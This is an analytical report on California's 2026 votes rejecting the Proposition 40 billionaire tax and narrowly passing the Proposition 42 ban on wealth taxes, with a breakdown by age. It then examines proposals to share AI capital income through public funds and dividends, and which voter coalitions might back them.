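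## What happened when California voted on taxing billionaires' wealth?

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth, by about 53 to 47 percent. They narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. The votes followed a long, expensive campaign of the kind that opinion polls on AI wealth leave out. Roughly seven in ten voters aged 65 and over opposed the billionaire tax, though hardly any of them would have owed it.

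### What the two measures did

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of the state's billionaires. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion, so the smallest bill at the full rate was $55 million, according to *PROP 40*, a critical voter guide from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Taxpayers could spread the payments over five years for an extra charge of 15 percent. The tax applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. It exempted real estate that people owned directly, pensions, and nearly all retirement accounts.

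Proposition 40 reserved 90 percent of the revenue for health care and 10 percent for education and food assistance. Its sponsor, the health care workers' union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West (SEIU-UHW), wanted to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. Medi-Cal covers nearly 15 million people, including 2.2 million older and disabled people, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, so some older Californians stood to gain. A typical older voter would not have paid the tax but would also have received little directly, because most Americans over 65 get their main health insurance from Medicare, a federal program, and the measure offered no dividend to residents.

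Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, almost anything a person owns apart from land and buildings. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* lists business interests, intellectual property and financial assets, including those in retirement accounts. The measure also bans most new retroactive taxes. GrowSF, which supported the measure, notes in its guide *Proposition 42* (2026) that California can still tax income and capital gains. If both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had received more votes, it would have voided the billionaire tax.

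Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) gives the official count on the evening of November 9.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40, tax on billionaires | 5,159,356 (47.1%) | 5,789,026 (52.9%) |
| Proposition 42, ban on new wealth taxes | 5,612,642 (51.7%) | 5,244,738 (48.3%) |

By November 13, with about 96 percent of the votes in, Proposition 42's lead had shrunk to 2.6 points, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The state is due to certify the results on December 11.

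The lead had been much larger at first. With nearly 60 percent of the votes counted, support for Proposition 42 stood at 54 percent, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026), an article for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. About 53 percent of the ballots counted over the following days must have been against it. Californians who return their ballots late tend to be younger, so younger and older voters probably differed on Proposition 42 too.

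### A campaign about retirement accounts

A firefighters' union and a police officers' union promoted Proposition 42, the Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act, in digital ads and mailers as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. Billionaires supplied most of the money, $159 million, according to Yu and colleagues. In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, SEIU-UHW's side called the measure "just another billionaire-funded trick."

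The California Secretary of State also published the supporters' main argument, that a tax on savings is double taxation because people already paid tax on the money when they earned it. This is true of ordinary savings but not of a traditional 401(k), where savers pay no income tax on their contributions until they withdraw the money.

Opponents of Proposition 40 used the same theme. Their attack ads, text messages and mailers claimed that the tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts, according to Kiernan's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*. Proposition 40 exempted nearly all such accounts, so this was a prediction about later laws. The prediction had some basis, since two thirds of the legislature could have amended any part of the act, including the $1 billion threshold, as the Hoover Institution points out. California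 also has a record of prolonging temporary taxes, such as the surcharge on high incomes that voters approved in 2012 and extended in 2016.

Proposition 40's constitutional clause authorized only a one-time tax on billionaires, so a court might have struck down a broader tax. More importantly, the constitution already let the legislature tax financial assets, and defeating Proposition 40 did not take that power away. A voter worried only about retirement savings could have voted for both measures, at the risk that the second would cancel the first.

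The committee that led the opposition, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, according to the Associated Press' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Kiernan puts the whole effort at nearly $400 million, and EconoTimes' *California Voters Reject Billionaire Tax After Tech-Backed Opposition* (2026) cites The Guardian's figure of almost $425 million.

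The donors had far more at stake than the committee raised. At least six billionaires, including Google's founders, Brin and Larry Page, announced before the January deadline that they were leaving California. The Hoover Institution put their combined wealth at about $536 billion. If the state had proved that they still lived there on January 1, they would have owed almost $27 billion, around 80 times the committee's total.

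SEIU-UHW could not match this. Kiernan reports that the billionaires' rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures early in the year, which left it little to answer the ads.

### How support fell

In March, 52 percent of voters backed the tax in a University of California, Berkeley, poll, according to KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax*. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research organization, found slightly more support in May, according to its *Key Findings* (2026). The later figures in the table come from NBC Palm Springs (2026), Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026) and Newsweek.

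| Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| PPIC, May, likely voters | 54% | 45% |
| Berkeley, August | 48% | 41% |
| PPIC, early September, likely voters | 52% | 46% |
| PPIC, mid-October, likely voters | 46% | 52% |
| Berkeley, October, registered voters | 45% | 43% |
| Result, November 9 count | 47% | 53% |

The two October polls seem to contradict each other mainly because they recorded different shares of undecided voters. PPIC recorded almost none, while 12 percent of Berkeley's respondents were undecided. If everyone else in the Berkeley poll voted as they had said they would, about five out of six of the undecided must have voted no. Undecided voters often vote no on ballot measures because a no vote leaves things as they are.

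In September, many voters had evidently not connected the measures. KQED's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reports that likely voters favored the billionaire tax and also favored the two measures that could cancel it, the ban and Proposition 41. Proposition 41 failed in November. By election day most people seem to have understood the connection, since nearly the same number voted for the tax as voted against the ban.

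### The age gap

In PPIC's May survey, 75 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 34 supported the tax, as did 71 percent of renters and 76 percent of Democrats (*Becerra, Hilton Lead Governor's Race; Majority Back Billionaire Wealth Tax*, 2026). Older voters and homeowners were split, and 82 percent of Republicans opposed it.

Young voters seem to have kept supporting the tax through the autumn. In an October survey, 76 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 29 supported it (Maxwell, 2026, *Gen Z Could Make or Break California's Billionaire Tax*). In the Associated Press' survey of people who voted, a majority of those under 30 backed the tax, while roughly 70 percent of those aged 65 and over opposed it.

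Support among older voters fell from about half to roughly 30 percent. If they cast 30 percent of the votes, about their share of the national electorate in 2024, that drop would account for 6 of the 7 points that total support lost between May and November. The comparison is rough because PPIC's oldest group probably starts at 55 and the two surveys used different methods, but it suggests that the campaign worked mostly on older people.

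Voters 65 and over also decided the result. On the same assumption about their share of the vote, about 54 percent of voters under 65 supported the tax. It would have won a majority of under-65s even if older voters had cast only a sixth of the ballots. In the French and Swiss pension votes, by contrast, younger people also opposed the reforms.

The tax failed by about 630,000 votes out of about 11 million cast on the measure. Turnout among young people would have had to be far higher for it to pass. If the additional voters under 30 had split 76 to 24 in favor, supporters would have needed 1.2 million of them.

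In the May survey, the youngest group was about 25 points more favorable to the tax than the oldest, but it is harder to say how much of that gap is due to age. Party could explain about 9 points if the share of Republicans were 15 points higher among older likely voters than among the youngest. Homeownership could explain a similar amount if three quarters of the older group and a quarter of the youngest owned their homes. These explanations overlap because homeowners are more often Republicans, so together they probably leave some of the gap unexplained.

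Support for the tax varied less by income than by age. About half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it, compared with about four in ten voters with higher incomes, according to the Associated Press.

### Would the tax have raised money?

California's 200 or so billionaires own about $2 trillion, so a 5 percent tax on their wealth would come to $100 billion. SEIU-UHW promised that amount, and a National Bureau of Economic Research paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters gave roughly the same estimate, according to Newsweek. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected only "tens of billions" over several years. The Hoover Institution's guide estimates that the tax would have collected about $40 billion but left the state at least $25 billion worse off in the long run, after counting lost income tax. Another Hoover paper puts the net loss at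 $38.9 billion.

Part of the dispute is about who lived in California on January 1. Without the $536 billion that belonged to the departing billionaires, a 5 percent tax could raise at most $73 billion. Exempt property and disputes over the value of private companies would have reduced that total further. Supporters replied that the measure was filed only 77 days before the deadline, and that this was too little time for anyone to move their legal residence.

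The larger disagreement is over income tax. Hoover treats a billionaire's departure as a permanent loss of income tax revenue that grows every year. If the yearly loss is *L*, the discount rate *r* and the growth rate *g*, the present value of the loss is *L* / (*r* − *g*). When *r* exceeds *g* by 3 percentage points, each $1 billion in yearly losses has a present value of about $33 billion.

For $40 billion of revenue to become a net loss of $25 billion, the state would have to lose $65 billion in today's money, or nearly $2 billion a year. The drafter's paper estimates that all of California's billionaires together pay only $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, so the state would have to lose three fifths of that permanently. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a loss of less than $1 billion a year, in which case California would come out ahead even with Hoover's low revenue estimate.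 Hoover's conclusion therefore holds only if billionaires pay more income tax than the drafter's paper estimates, most of them leave, or the calculation gives a lot of weight to the distant future.

Neither side's figures include the companies that founders might have started in California if they had stayed. Hoover thinks this loss could be serious but concedes that nobody has had time to measure it. Supporters pointed out that California taxes corporations on their sales in the state, wherever the owners live.

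### Why the tax lost

The timing of the drop in support for the tax is consistent with the advertising having had an effect. In PPIC's polls, the tax went from a 6-point lead to a 6-point deficit in about six weeks of the autumn campaign. The ads were about savings, and opinion seems to have shifted most among people old enough to have savings. But money alone was not enough to win, since voters rejected Proposition 41, which Building a Better California also backed. Support for the tax in the Berkeley polls had already fallen by 4 points between March and August, before the autumn campaign.

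Governor Gavin Newsom's opposition probably mattered less than the advertising did. He had come out against the tax by August, according to KALW's *Poll*, but it still led in September. Republicans already opposed the tax, but Newsom could make a no vote respectable among Democrats. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, usually Democratic allies, helped by joining the opposition. They worried about how the state would divide the revenue and what would happen to the budget if rich people left. Newsom offered an alternative, a national minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, and endorsed Proposition 42.

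It was reasonable to fear that billionaires would leave, because California gets 40 to 50 percent of its income tax from the top 1 percent of earners. In May, Newsom raised the state's revenue forecast by $16.5 billion, mainly because of capital gains from AI-related stocks, according to PPIC. The state already relied partly on AI capital income, and voters could see that this income might move away. Because of the measure's January deadline, billionaires could not avoid this tax by leaving after the election, but they might still leave if they expected another one. Mark Zuckerberg, at least, had promised to stay for eight years, in a deal with Meta that would have helped him pay the tax without giving up control of the company.

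The way Proposition 40 was drafted explains less of the opposition to it than it first appears. According to Yu and colleagues, many Democratic leaders said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how the measure was written. Its deadline was retroactive, its formula for valuing private companies could overvalue them, and the money would have run out by 2029, although about two thirds of the Medi-Cal cuts fall after 2030. Voters who rejected the tax for such reasons also had reason to vote against the ban in Proposition 42, to leave room for a better version. Yet only about 85,000 more people voted against the ban than voted for the tax. Unless many people voted yes on both, few of those who rejected the tax can have wanted a different one.

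Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places the result in a long history of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. PPIC's May survey partly supports this view, since a majority of likely voters preferred lower taxes and fewer services. But 60 percent of likely voters also favored higher taxes on some of the largest corporations, and the state's voters have twice approved the surcharge on high incomes. Voters seem to object more to taxing what people own than to taxing the rich. That objection is familiar to many older homeowners, and it led to Proposition 13, the 1978 measure that still limits California's property taxes.

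Of these explanations, the campaign about savings best accounts for when support fell and among whom. But its ads also warned of departures and repeated Newsom's arguments, and no experiment isolated the effect of the savings message, so nobody can say how many votes each message changed.

### Switzerland's vote on large inheritances

A year earlier, on November 30, 2025, 78 percent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. The youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed it to pay for climate policy. Only about 2,500 people in the country had fortunes above the threshold. The government opposed the tax, and several owners of family companies said they would emigrate or that their heirs would have to sell the firm.

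Age cannot explain that defeat, because most younger voters must have rejected the tax too. In California, by contrast, most people under 65 seem to have supported the billionaire tax.

Swiss voters did not reject all taxes on wealth either. Every canton already taxes wealth each year, starting far below 50 million francs. The proposal combined a very high rate with climate spending, which older Swiss voters support less than younger ones do. It also would have taxed spouses and children, whom most cantons exempt from inheritance tax.

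The California and Swiss proposals would have taxed fortunes from any source, not just AI, and neither would have paid residents a dividend, so the votes cannot show how older people would vote if they received part of the money. The Swiss result does show that a tax can lose heavily among people of all ages even when almost nobody has to pay it. In California, a campaign about retirement savings accompanied a large loss of support among older voters even though the tax exempted those savings. Such a campaign would have a better argument against a tax that lowered the price of AI shares, because retirement accounts really would lose value.

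SEIU-UHW plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The union would first have to persuade voters to amend the constitution again. The constitutional ban on taxing financial assets and intellectual property covers shares in AI companies and probably the software they own, so a new California tax on AI would have to fall on income, profits or sales. The ban does not restrict what Congress can tax.

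## Which taxes on AI capital could win support across age groups?

California's billionaire tax offered most older voters no direct benefit. Several newer proposals would pay every resident, usually by making the public a part owner of AI companies. The largest proposal has little chance of passing for now, and the versions that interest both American parties might pay each person only a few dollars a year.

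### Half the stock of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. According to a summary of the bill, it would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would in effect create another 100 million for a public fund, halving the value of each existing share.

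Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices, his office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per resident. Sanders also wants to use the money for health care, education and housing, but at first a $1,000 payment to each resident would take all of it. The payment would also depend on share prices, and a 40 percent fall in the companies' value would cut it to about $600. The fund would own half of the companies and so bear half of any losses, although Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear them.

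Paying out 5 percent could be difficult because the bill prohibits the fund from selling shares, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay their shareholders $700 billion in total. Most large technology companies pay out around 1 percent of their value or less, and developers that lose money usually pay nothing. The government could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

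The bill is unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, the Congressional Research Service notes in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

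Legal scholars proposed collecting the tax in stock, and wrote in an LPE Project article that Sanders had "put our idea into practice." Law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to secure the public's place as a co-owner of AI. The cost to savers of a tax paid in stock depends on its rate, whoever proposes it.

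### Smaller stakes, and accounts for individuals

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Trump administration that AI companies donate shares to such a fund, and Quartz reported in July 2026 that the two sides were in active discussions.

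As of that month, the White House had published no details. Congress would at least have to create the fund, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. Fortune (2026) notes that income from the shares the government already owns goes back to the government with no specified use. A donation alone would therefore not give people any money.

The sums would also be small. A 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A yearly payout of 5 percent on that stake would give each American about $9.

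Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting any government shares in AI companies into Trump Accounts, which start with a $1,000 government deposit for young children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund (Mueller 2026, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*). Bessent's version would give retirees nothing directly.

Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, wants to go further with what he calls universal basic capital, in which everyone would own some of the economy's productive assets. His article *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes two versions, neither of which is before Congress. In the first, large technology companies would contribute 1 percent of their market value each year to the children's accounts. In the second, all large listed companies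 would contribute 2 percent of their value in shares each year to a fund that supplements Social Security. Every adult who votes would receive an account that follows the stock market, but would have to wait at least 20 years to use it. American listed companies are worth more than $60 trillion, so the second version would collect over $1.2 trillion a year, more than twice what the federal corporate tax raises.

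In Britain, the Labour member of Parliament Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would acquire stakes in return for public help. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) gives the example of data centers waiting for electricity connections, for which Microsoft has received dates as late as 2033. If the government connected a data center years earlier, the fund would share in the profit. Savers would lose nothing they already own, although other businesses waiting for electricity might have to wait longer.

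Byrne's fund is one legislator's proposal, not government policy. It would expand Britain's existing £500 million sovereign AI fund. A 5 percent payout from the existing fund would give each resident about 36 pence a year. At that rate, paying everyone £200, the smaller of the old winter fuel payments, would require a fund of roughly £275 billion. *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence*, an article on Lib Dem Voice, a site for Liberal Democrat supporters, proposes a similar fund to which companies might contribute shares in return for using public computing facilities.

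### What four households would gain or lose

The table applies Sanders's bill to four hypothetical people. The renter and the poorer retiree own no shares. The worker is 45 and has $100,000 in a typical retirement fund, about $22,000 of it in AI-linked companies. The wealthy retiree has $2 million in an S&P 500 index fund, at least 40 percent of it in such companies. The calculation assumes that everyone receives $1,000 a year for life and discounts future money at 5 percent.

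| | Years left to live | Loss on shares, at most | Value of the payments today | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young renter | 60 | $0 | $19,000 | +$19,000 |
| Worker with a retirement account | 35 | $11,000 | $16,500 | +$5,500 |
| Retiree living on Social Security | 15 | $0 | $10,600 | +$10,600 |
| Wealthy retiree | 15 | $400,000 | $10,600 | −$389,400 |

These losses are upper limits because the bill takes half of only the AI part of each business. Even at these limits, most older households would come out ahead. A typical retirement fund for a 65-year-old holds fewer shares than the worker's, with about 13 percent of the balance in AI-linked companies, so it would lose at most 6.5 percent. A single 65-year-old would therefore break even with a balance of about $160,000, and a couple with about $325,000. If the single person held everything in an S&P 500 fund, the break-even balance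 would be about $53,000. About half of families aged 65 to 74 have no retirement account, and the median balance among the rest is about $200,000.

Universal basic capital would divide the same people differently. The 1 percent levy would cost the worker up to $220 a year and the wealthy retiree up to $8,000, and all the money would go to children. The 2 percent levy would put about $4,500 a year into each account if every adult voted, or about $7,700 if turnout matched 2024. The worker would lose about $1,000 a year in share value but gain overall, while the wealthy retiree would lose $40,000 a year. The retiree living on Social Security would lose nothing but would probably die before the account paid out.

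### Possible coalitions

Young people and retirees who own little stock gain from an equal payment. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, has started a petition, *Tell Congress*, for Sanders's bill. The Alliance for Retired Americans, which grew out of the union movement, would be a natural ally among pensioners, though it has mostly campaigned on Social Security and Medicare. The coalition would be large but hard to bring to the polls, because young people and poorer retirees vote less than well-off retirees.

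These allies would also disagree about how to spend the money. If Congress gave the whole $350 billion to Social Security, the money would cover roughly three quarters of the shortfall expected in 2033, even if the fund had not grown by then. That would spare the average retiree about $4,000 a year in benefit cuts, four times what they would get from an equal payment. The young renter would get nothing until retirement, unless the money replaced a tax increase that Congress would otherwise have used to fill the gap.

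A second coalition would unite retirement savers of all ages with founders and investors against any tax on shares. This coalition won in California. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, makes the coalition's case with figures from the investment company Fidelity showing that the average 401(k) balance rose by 11 percent in a year. An 11 percent gain on $200,000 would be $22,000, more than Sanders's payment would provide in 20 years. But large accounts and new contributions raise the average, and people without an account gained nothing.

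Pension funds have a reason to join this coalition. Axios asks whether diluting 401(k)s and public pension funds would take money from the people the bill is meant to help. Public pension trustees have a legal duty to their funds' members, so they would find it hard to give up half of a large holding without compensation. Retired members, though, would usually receive the same pension as before.

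The founders also disagree among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with stakes in AI. Altman has suggested that large companies hand over 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year. At that rate, the private owners' stake would halve in about 27 years. In Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Altman meets Sanders and agrees with his aim but finds 50 percent too extreme. Savers who followed the founders might therefore pay a smaller tax instead of none.

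A third coalition would unite pensioners and health care workers behind a tax that pays for pensions and care. Proposition 40 was close to this model, but most older people do not depend on the program it would mainly have funded. Swiss voters also rejected the 2015 inheritance tax that would have helped pay for the state pension. So earmarking revenue for older people does not guarantee their support, although nobody has tested an earmark that would prevent an imminent pension cut.

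AARP, the largest American organization for older people, would matter greatly to this coalition. In 2005 it led the opposition to President George W. Bush's plan to move part of workers' Social Security contributions into private investment accounts. It presents Social Security as an earned benefit, and paying for it with AI companies' shares would weaken that claim. AARP also campaigns for workplace savings plans, so it represents people on both sides of the question.

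Unions are divided too, and in California they campaigned on opposite sides. The 2025 AI program of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, focused on bargaining rights and workplace protections, which offer little to retirees.

A fourth coalition could form across party lines in favor of public ownership. President Donald Trump has talked about a partnership between AI companies and the public and, according to Gardels, has said that his supporters and Sanders's "are not that far apart." Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution," or giving people assets, to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Newsom, who opposed the billionaire tax, also supports universal basic capital. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, likes the idea of a public fund but wants individual accounts to hold broad index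 funds, with no direct government ownership of AI companies.

This coalition faces the least opposition because its members have not yet had to agree on who pays. Sanders wants a compulsory transfer, and Trump wants voluntary ones. Bessent's accounts would go to children, while Sanders's payments would go to everyone. Donated shares may also be worth less than they appear. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

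Critics on both left and right object to a government that owns the companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute warns that it could not remain neutral while also buying from, taxing and investigating them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's oil fund has not made oil companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the Norwegian government's climate policy. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, fears that a fund would lead citizens to identify with the companies' profits. Older people are now keener than the young to see AI regulated, but a retiree who relied on a yearly AI payment might come to oppose safety rules that reduced it.

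### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The legislature first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived in the state since 1959, so a newcomer would have received $50 and a longtime resident $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Zobel v. Williams*, and Alaska has since paid everyone, including children, the same amount. An equal payment per person favors families with children over pensioners. With Sanders's $1,000 payment, a couple with two children would receive $4,000 and a retired couple $2,000.

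Alaskans became attached to the dividend. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, a margin too large to depend on any single age group. A 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, which supports cash payments, found that nearly two thirds of Alaskans would rather pay a state income tax than lose the dividend. In 1984, about 70 percent preferred losing the dividend to paying an income tax.

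Alaska introduced a longevity bonus for residents aged 65 and over in 1972 and eventually paid them up to $250 a month. The legislature closed it to new applicants in the 1990s, and Governor Frank Murkowski ended it in 2003. The state's universal dividend, which had far more recipients to defend it, survived.

Alaskans began to disagree over the dividend when oil revenue fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half, to $1,022. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election promising to restore it in full, then proposed deep cuts to other spending. He vetoed a program of monthly payments to poor older residents but restored it within weeks after protests. Those residents had nearly lost a more valuable payment in exchange for a larger dividend.

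Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion, about $120,000 per resident. The state draws roughly 5 percent of the fund's value each year, the same rate as in Sanders's bill, but less than a fifth of that money reached residents in 2025, as a dividend of $1,000. Most of the rest paid for public services. Congress would also have to choose how to divide an AI fund's money between dividends and public services, and Alaska's experience suggests that the dividend would be popular but that its size would be in dispute every year.

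### Design choices that move votes

Opponents in California won over many older voters by warning about retirement accounts, so exempting those accounts is an obvious precaution. Exempting them works for a wealth tax or a capital gains tax, but with a tax on companies the government would have to compensate the accounts instead.

Compensating retirement accounts would be expensive. Steven Rosenthal and Livia Mucciolo of the Tax Policy Center estimated that Americans' taxable accounts held only about 27 percent of US corporate stock in 2022. Most of the rest belonged to foreigners and retirement accounts. If retirement accounts own 30 percent of the AI companies, fully compensating them would use up about $2 trillion of Sanders's $7 trillion. But a tax on companies also falls on foreign shareholders, who own perhaps two fifths of the stock and cannot vote.

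A threshold can likewise apply to companies or people. Sanders's $200 million threshold spares small AI businesses but does little for small savers, who mostly own shares in large companies. A personal threshold protects these savers directly, but opponents can warn, as they did about Proposition 40, that legislators might lower it later. That argument would be harder to make if only voters could change the threshold.

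The choice between cash now and a larger fund later divides voters by age more than any other choice. Suppose the fund earns 7 percent a year after inflation. It can pay $1,000 per person immediately, with payments growing by 2 percent a year, or pay nothing for ten years and then start at about $2,000. At a 5 percent discount rate, waiting raises the present value of the payments from $27,800 to $31,600 for someone with 60 years left to live, but lowers it from $12,100 to $5,700 for someone with 15 years left.

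A compromise could give everyone the same amount, paid in cash to older people and into accounts for younger people. This would suit people's financial interests and match the preference for ownership among young people in Just Capital's survey. But some young renters need the money now and would have reason to resent a rule that made only the young wait.

### Would the companies leave or invest less?

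Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's tax to drive AI companies abroad. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the tax would deter innovation and hand China the lead. Responding to the general argument about capital flight, Gardels says that companies built on huge American investments will not move to Europe or China. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

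The stronger objection is that the tax would discourage investment in companies that do not exist yet. A one-time tax on existing wealth need not discourage investment if nobody expects another. Sanders's tax is one-time for each company, but a new company would owe it as soon as its AI sales reached $200 million. If investors expect a startup to be worth $10 billion, their claim on it is worth about $5 billion after the tax, so they will invest less. A company with $199 million in AI sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing or split in two.

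A broader and lower levy would avoid the worst of this. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that it could not reduce its contribution by moving its headquarters. They also expect most income in a fully automated economy to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots, and very little to AI software. If they are right, a fund that held the whole stock market would be safer than one that held only shares in AI developers, which would miss most of that income.

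The Hoover Institution points out that oil stays in the ground whatever its owners do, whereas the value of AI companies depends on continued innovation. It also warns that future governments might spend the fund on other priorities. When Congress created Social Security in 1935, it planned to build up large reserves, but political pressure largely ended that plan within four years. Canada has done better with an independent board that invests its national pension fund, now worth more than C$700 billion. Changing the fund's rules requires broad agreement between the national government and the provinces.

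### Would sharing profits slow automation?

Revenue from a tax on profits would pay people who lose income to AI, but the tax might not reduce the number of jobs lost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies that both employ workers and sell to them. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, while the loss from that worker's reduced spending is spread across all the companies in the industry. Each company therefore automates more than is best for them as a group.

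A company keeps automating until

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

where *s* is the saving from automating one worker's task, *ℓ* is the spending lost to the industry, *N* is the number of companies, *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder, and *α* is the fraction of tasks automated. If the companies acted together, they would count the whole of *ℓ* instead of *ℓ*/*N*.

If seven companies each pay $50,000 per worker and AI can do the same work for $15,000, replacing a worker saves $35,000. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, the industry loses $17,500 in sales for each worker replaced, but the company that replaces the worker bears only $2,500 of that loss. Each company then automates 65 percent of its tasks, although total profits would be highest at 35 percent.

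A 30 percent tax on profits would not change how much a company automates, because a company that keeps 70 percent of its profit still makes the most money by automating 65 percent of its tasks. An equal payment to everyone wouldn't change this either, since it raises sales by the same amount however much each company automates. Giving workers half of all profits would lower the share of tasks automated only to about 64 percent. A tax of $15,000 on each automated task would lower it to 35 percent, because each company would then pay for the sales that its competitors lose.

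The result depends on the assumption that owners spend less of their income in the industry than workers do. In a real economy, some of what owners save pays for new data centers and becomes other people's wages, so the loss might be smaller than in the example. Someone who wants to redistribute AI income without slowing the technology would count the finding in favor of a profit tax.

In the model, a tax on automation would leave both owners and workers better off, so retirement savers should support it. Pensioners would have another reason to support it, since it would preserve wages and the pension contributions funded by those wages. But savers would see the companies they invest in pay the tax, while the benefit would come from fewer layoffs at other companies.

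### Who decides how fast the payments grow?

A coalition that won these payments would still have to protect their value. Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income must keep pace with capital income, or it will become irrelevant in a growing economy. They cautiously predict that capital owners would lobby for it to grow more slowly. If capital income grew 5 percent a year faster than prices, a $1,000 payment linked to capital income would be worth about $2,650 in today's money after 20 years, while one linked only to prices would still be worth $1,000.

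Older people lose less when payments are weakly indexed, because they will receive fewer of the later payments. Owners could therefore offer a larger payment now in exchange for slower growth in later payments, and many older voters would gain from accepting. A change of index can have a large effect. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government linked Britain's basic state pension to prices alone, and over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth.

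Giving people shares solves this problem, because their income rises automatically with the companies' profits. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. That condition might be unpopular with 80-year-olds who need money for care and would rather sell at once.

### Changing who votes

Another way to build a majority is to add younger voters. The British government announced in July 2025 that, in time for the next general election, it would lower the voting age to 16 for all elections. The change would add about 1.6 million people, roughly 3 percent of the electorate, and reduce the share of potential voters aged 65 and over by less than one percentage point.

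New voters would split their support among parties. In a July 2025 poll of 500 British 16- and 17-year-olds for ITV News, 33 percent backed Labour and 20 percent Reform UK. Only 18 percent said they would definitely vote. Germany let 16-year-olds vote in the 2024 European election, and voters under 25 gave the far-right AfD 16 percent and the Greens 11 percent. These figures don't measure how young people would vote on a tax, but parties of the left can't count on their votes.

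Lowering the voting age may create lasting voting habits. Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer found that turnout in two Austrian local elections was roughly 8 to 10 percentage points higher among 16- and 17-year-olds than among 18- to 20-year-olds. Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that, several years later, Scots who could first vote at 16 or 17 were still voting at higher rates than those who had to wait until 18.

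Some evidence also suggests that younger electorates change budgets. Many American states let people register to vote before they turn 18. Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues found that this policy raised turnout among young people and shifted state spending toward higher education. Students benefit directly from that spending, though, so the finding may not apply to a tax on AI capital.

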